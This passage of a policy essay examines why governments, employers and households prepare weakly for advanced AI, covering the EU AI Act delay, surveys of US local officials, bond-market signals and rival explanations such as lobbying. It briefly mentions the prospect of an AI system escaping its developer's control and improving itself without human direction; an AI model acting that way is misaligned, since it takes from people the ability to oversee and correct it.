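Critics disagree about what a better policy would have been. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU's AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" instead of fixing it. The Council, which represents the member states, did act quickly. It agreed its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, less than four months after the Commission's proposal (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

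The delay may also matter less for advanced AI than it seems. Most of the postponed duties cover particular uses of AI, such as hiring and education, and the Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. The delay does reduce protection for people such as a job applicant whom a faulty program rejects in 2027, but the postponed duties were not designed to stop an AI system from escaping its developer's control.

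Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has relied on expected AI progress more directly than the Commission did. On 30 November 2026 he called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that a tipping point might be near at which AI improves itself without human direction. He plans to seek this agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Although he evidently does not think advanced AI is distant, he has so far produced no new law.

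### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Few researchers have asked politicians what they expect of AI. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) say they knew of only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI. They surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and a separate sample of 504 a year later. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys.

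| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 points in a year, and officials became much gloomier about the long term. This seems to match the middle step of the delay argument, in which concern produces demand for action. But their answers about particular effects between 2025 and 2050, such as job losses, surveillance and war, did not change significantly, and neither did their support for any specific policy. ChatGPT may have convinced officials that AI required some action without changing their views on what AI would do or which policies were needed. The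 surveys included no questions about when AI would reach any level of ability, so we can't tell from them whether officials came to expect faster progress.

Across both years, just over half of local officials said they were not well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Hatz and colleagues found this striking because state and national politicians were proposing many AI laws at the time. They conclude that this attention had not made local officials more confident.

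Most of the officials (76%) also thought the country would benefit from retraining people at risk of losing their jobs to automation. Only 24% thought it would benefit from a universal basic income, and 58% disagreed. These results are more than three years old and predate the hacking incidents of 2026 and all three state laws, so they are a poor guide to what officials think today.

### Employers and households

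Many employers have changed their hiring because of AI, but this is mostly a response to AI they can already buy. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that wants the EU to plan for sudden job losses, collected examples in 2025:

- IBM paused hiring for thousands of back-office jobs that it thought AI could do.
- The language-learning company Duolingo said it would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle.
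- About a quarter of chief executives in research by the accounting firm PwC planned to cut their workforce by at least 5% in the coming year because of generative AI.
- Organisations that used AI advertised 12% fewer jobs unrelated to AI.

IBM's hiring pause comes closest to preparation, since a company that expected no further progress in AI would have less reason to leave those jobs empty. But the pause prepares only IBM, not the people who would have applied. Similarly, the German tax advisers expected to keep most of the gains from automation themselves. The 12% figure is harder to interpret because organisations that adopt AI early may differ from others in many ways.

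National figures showed no sign of a shock at that point. EU unemployment was 5.8% in 2025, slightly lower than a year before. The Centre for Future Generations argues that such figures lag behind what happens inside companies, so governments should not wait for them to get worse. It wants officials to test whether benefits, schools and tax systems could cope if AI became able to do half of all knowledge work within three to five years, rather than the 20 to 25 that planners commonly assume. Such testing would count as preparation in the full sense and would cost little compared with paying the benefits.

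It is much harder to tell how households are responding to AI, because the same behaviour can have different causes. A family might save more because it expects AI to take a parent's job, or because mortgage rates have gone up. Another family might save less because it expects AI to make everybody rich. A student who switches from accounting to nursing may expect AI to do the accounts, or may have noticed that hospitals are hiring. To separate these causes, researchers would have to ask people when they expect advanced AI and then follow their savings, courses and job changes for several years. Golin and Rauh's experiment gives little reason to expect these beliefs to have a large effect on retraining.

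People have acted more visibly in groups. In July 2025 TikTok's content moderators in Germany went on strike because they feared AI was replacing them. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* reports that developers cancelled a record number of American data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. Morgan Stanley analysts thought public opposition was starting to constrain the industry. AI executives who spoke to Axios were surprised by how negative people were.

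### What interest rates might reveal

Some economists look for forecasts of AI in the bond market, because investors there commit money to their expectations. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) should rise if people expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill everyone. In both cases people have less reason to save, either because an extra dollar will matter less to them later or because they may not be alive to spend it. Fewer people then want to lend and more want to borrow, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate.

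A standard formula in economics expresses this as *r* ≈ *ρ* + *g*/*σ* + *δ*, where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth rate of their spending, *σ* is how willing they are to move spending from one year to another, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. The table uses *ρ* = 1% and *σ* = 1.

| What people expect | Growth per year | Extinction risk per year | Real interest rate |
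|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 0% | 31% |
| Ordinary growth with a risk of extinction | 2% | 5% | 8% |

These rates apply only if people are sure of their forecasts. If they instead see a 10% chance of 30% growth next year and a 90% chance of the usual 2%, the interest rate would be only about 5%. Such a belief would raise rates by about two percentage points, an increase that many other things could also cause.

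In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They suggested that either transformative AI (AI that would change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) was unlikely in that period, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Real yields on 30-year American government bonds then rose by about one percentage point between early 2023 and mid-2025, but remained far below the level that would reflect confident belief in explosive growth. The rise also can't be attributed to AI, because central banks and government borrowing affect the same yields.

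One objection is that growth may not make people want to save less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI only produced more of today's goods, people would soon have plenty of them, and an extra dollar would be worth less to them. But if AI also produced a drug that added twenty healthy years of life, a dollar could buy something in 2040 that no amount of money can buy now. People who expected such a drug might save more, which would push interest rates down.

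People may also not behave as the extinction half of the argument assumes. Someone who fears the end of the world might keep paying into a pension because it is useful only if the world survives. People plausibly think this way, although in a strict calculation it is a mistake, since a 50% chance of being dead halves the pension's expected value, while money spent today is certain to be enjoyed. The voters who told pollsters that extinction was likely but did not treat it as a priority probably did not take out large loans.

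*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives a further reason why expecting transformative AI would raise interest rates. In its model, AI takes over people's work, and the income goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. If Maresca is right, low rates are stronger evidence that people do not expect transformative AI soon. But households that do expect it also have an incentive to save more, which is another reason why savings figures alone reveal little about expectations.

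Bond traders may have underestimated AI, just as superforecasters did. A trader who noticed the mistake would have trouble profiting from it, because the bet might take decades to pay off and the winnings would be worth little if AI had made everyone rich or killed them. The trader could gain only if other investors changed their minds before advanced AI arrived.

Even a reliable reading of the bond market would provide little evidence about capability denial. An investor who agreed with Kapoor and colleagues that AI's economic effects will come slowly would see no reason for high interest rates, no matter how capable AI became.

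### Five explanations for weak preparation

Disbelief has at least four rivals as an explanation for weak preparation, and several of them may be at work in the same government.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it over the others | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | Officials who come to expect faster progress change their votes, although costs and lobbying stay the same | Hardly anyone has measured officials' forecasts |
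| No known remedy | Governments quickly adopt a safety method once somebody shows that it works | State laws let companies choose their own methods, and the EU lacked standards |
| Lobbying | Bills get weaker between draft and signature, although legislators' forecasts stay the same | California dropped audits and cut fines; New York's governor rewrote the bill |
| Cost | People who expect fast progress support cheap measures but reject expensive ones | Reporting laws passed easily; local officials opposed a basic income |
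| Waiting for others | Governments act soon after another government does | Three similar state laws within a year; Burnham wants international principles first |

Lobbying is the explanation with the best evidence, because anyone can compare the drafts of the laws. It explains why the laws were weaker than their sponsors wanted, but not why so few politicians proposed anything more ambitious, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. Companies also have less reason to fight a retraining programme than an audit.

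The lack of a remedy may explain more of why regulation has been limited than people recognize. Hubinger himself said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and a legislature can't require a method that nobody has. Politicians who take the danger seriously but don't know what to demand would be likely to pass a law that makes companies publish their own plans, but successful lobbying could produce the same law. A reliable safety test would help show which explanation is right, because politicians who had only lacked a remedy would make the test compulsory, while companies that had lobbied to avoid regulation would oppose it.

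In the American states, it is hard to tell whether legislators were waiting for other states to act or responding to lobbying, because companies asked for matching laws. Illinois went beyond California and New York by requiring annual audits, which a state that was only copying its neighbours would not have done. Congress may be the more important case. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, tried and failed in 2025 to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Illinois's Democratic governor, JB Pritzker, blamed federal inaction on politicians who were "captive to special interests". This is also a lobbying explanation, but it comes from a political opponent.

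It is hard to tell whether people oppose preparing for a danger because of the cost or because they doubt the danger, since the less likely they think it is, the less they will pay to avoid it. The laws that passed were cheap for the states. California's Department of Justice expected SB 53 to cost it about $2 million a year, and New York charges the developers. Voters' views on a benefit that starts only if unemployment rises sharply would help to separate the two reasons. Those who doubt that AI will take many jobs should have little objection, since they expect never to pay for it, while those who expect mass unemployment but think the benefit unaffordable should still oppose it.
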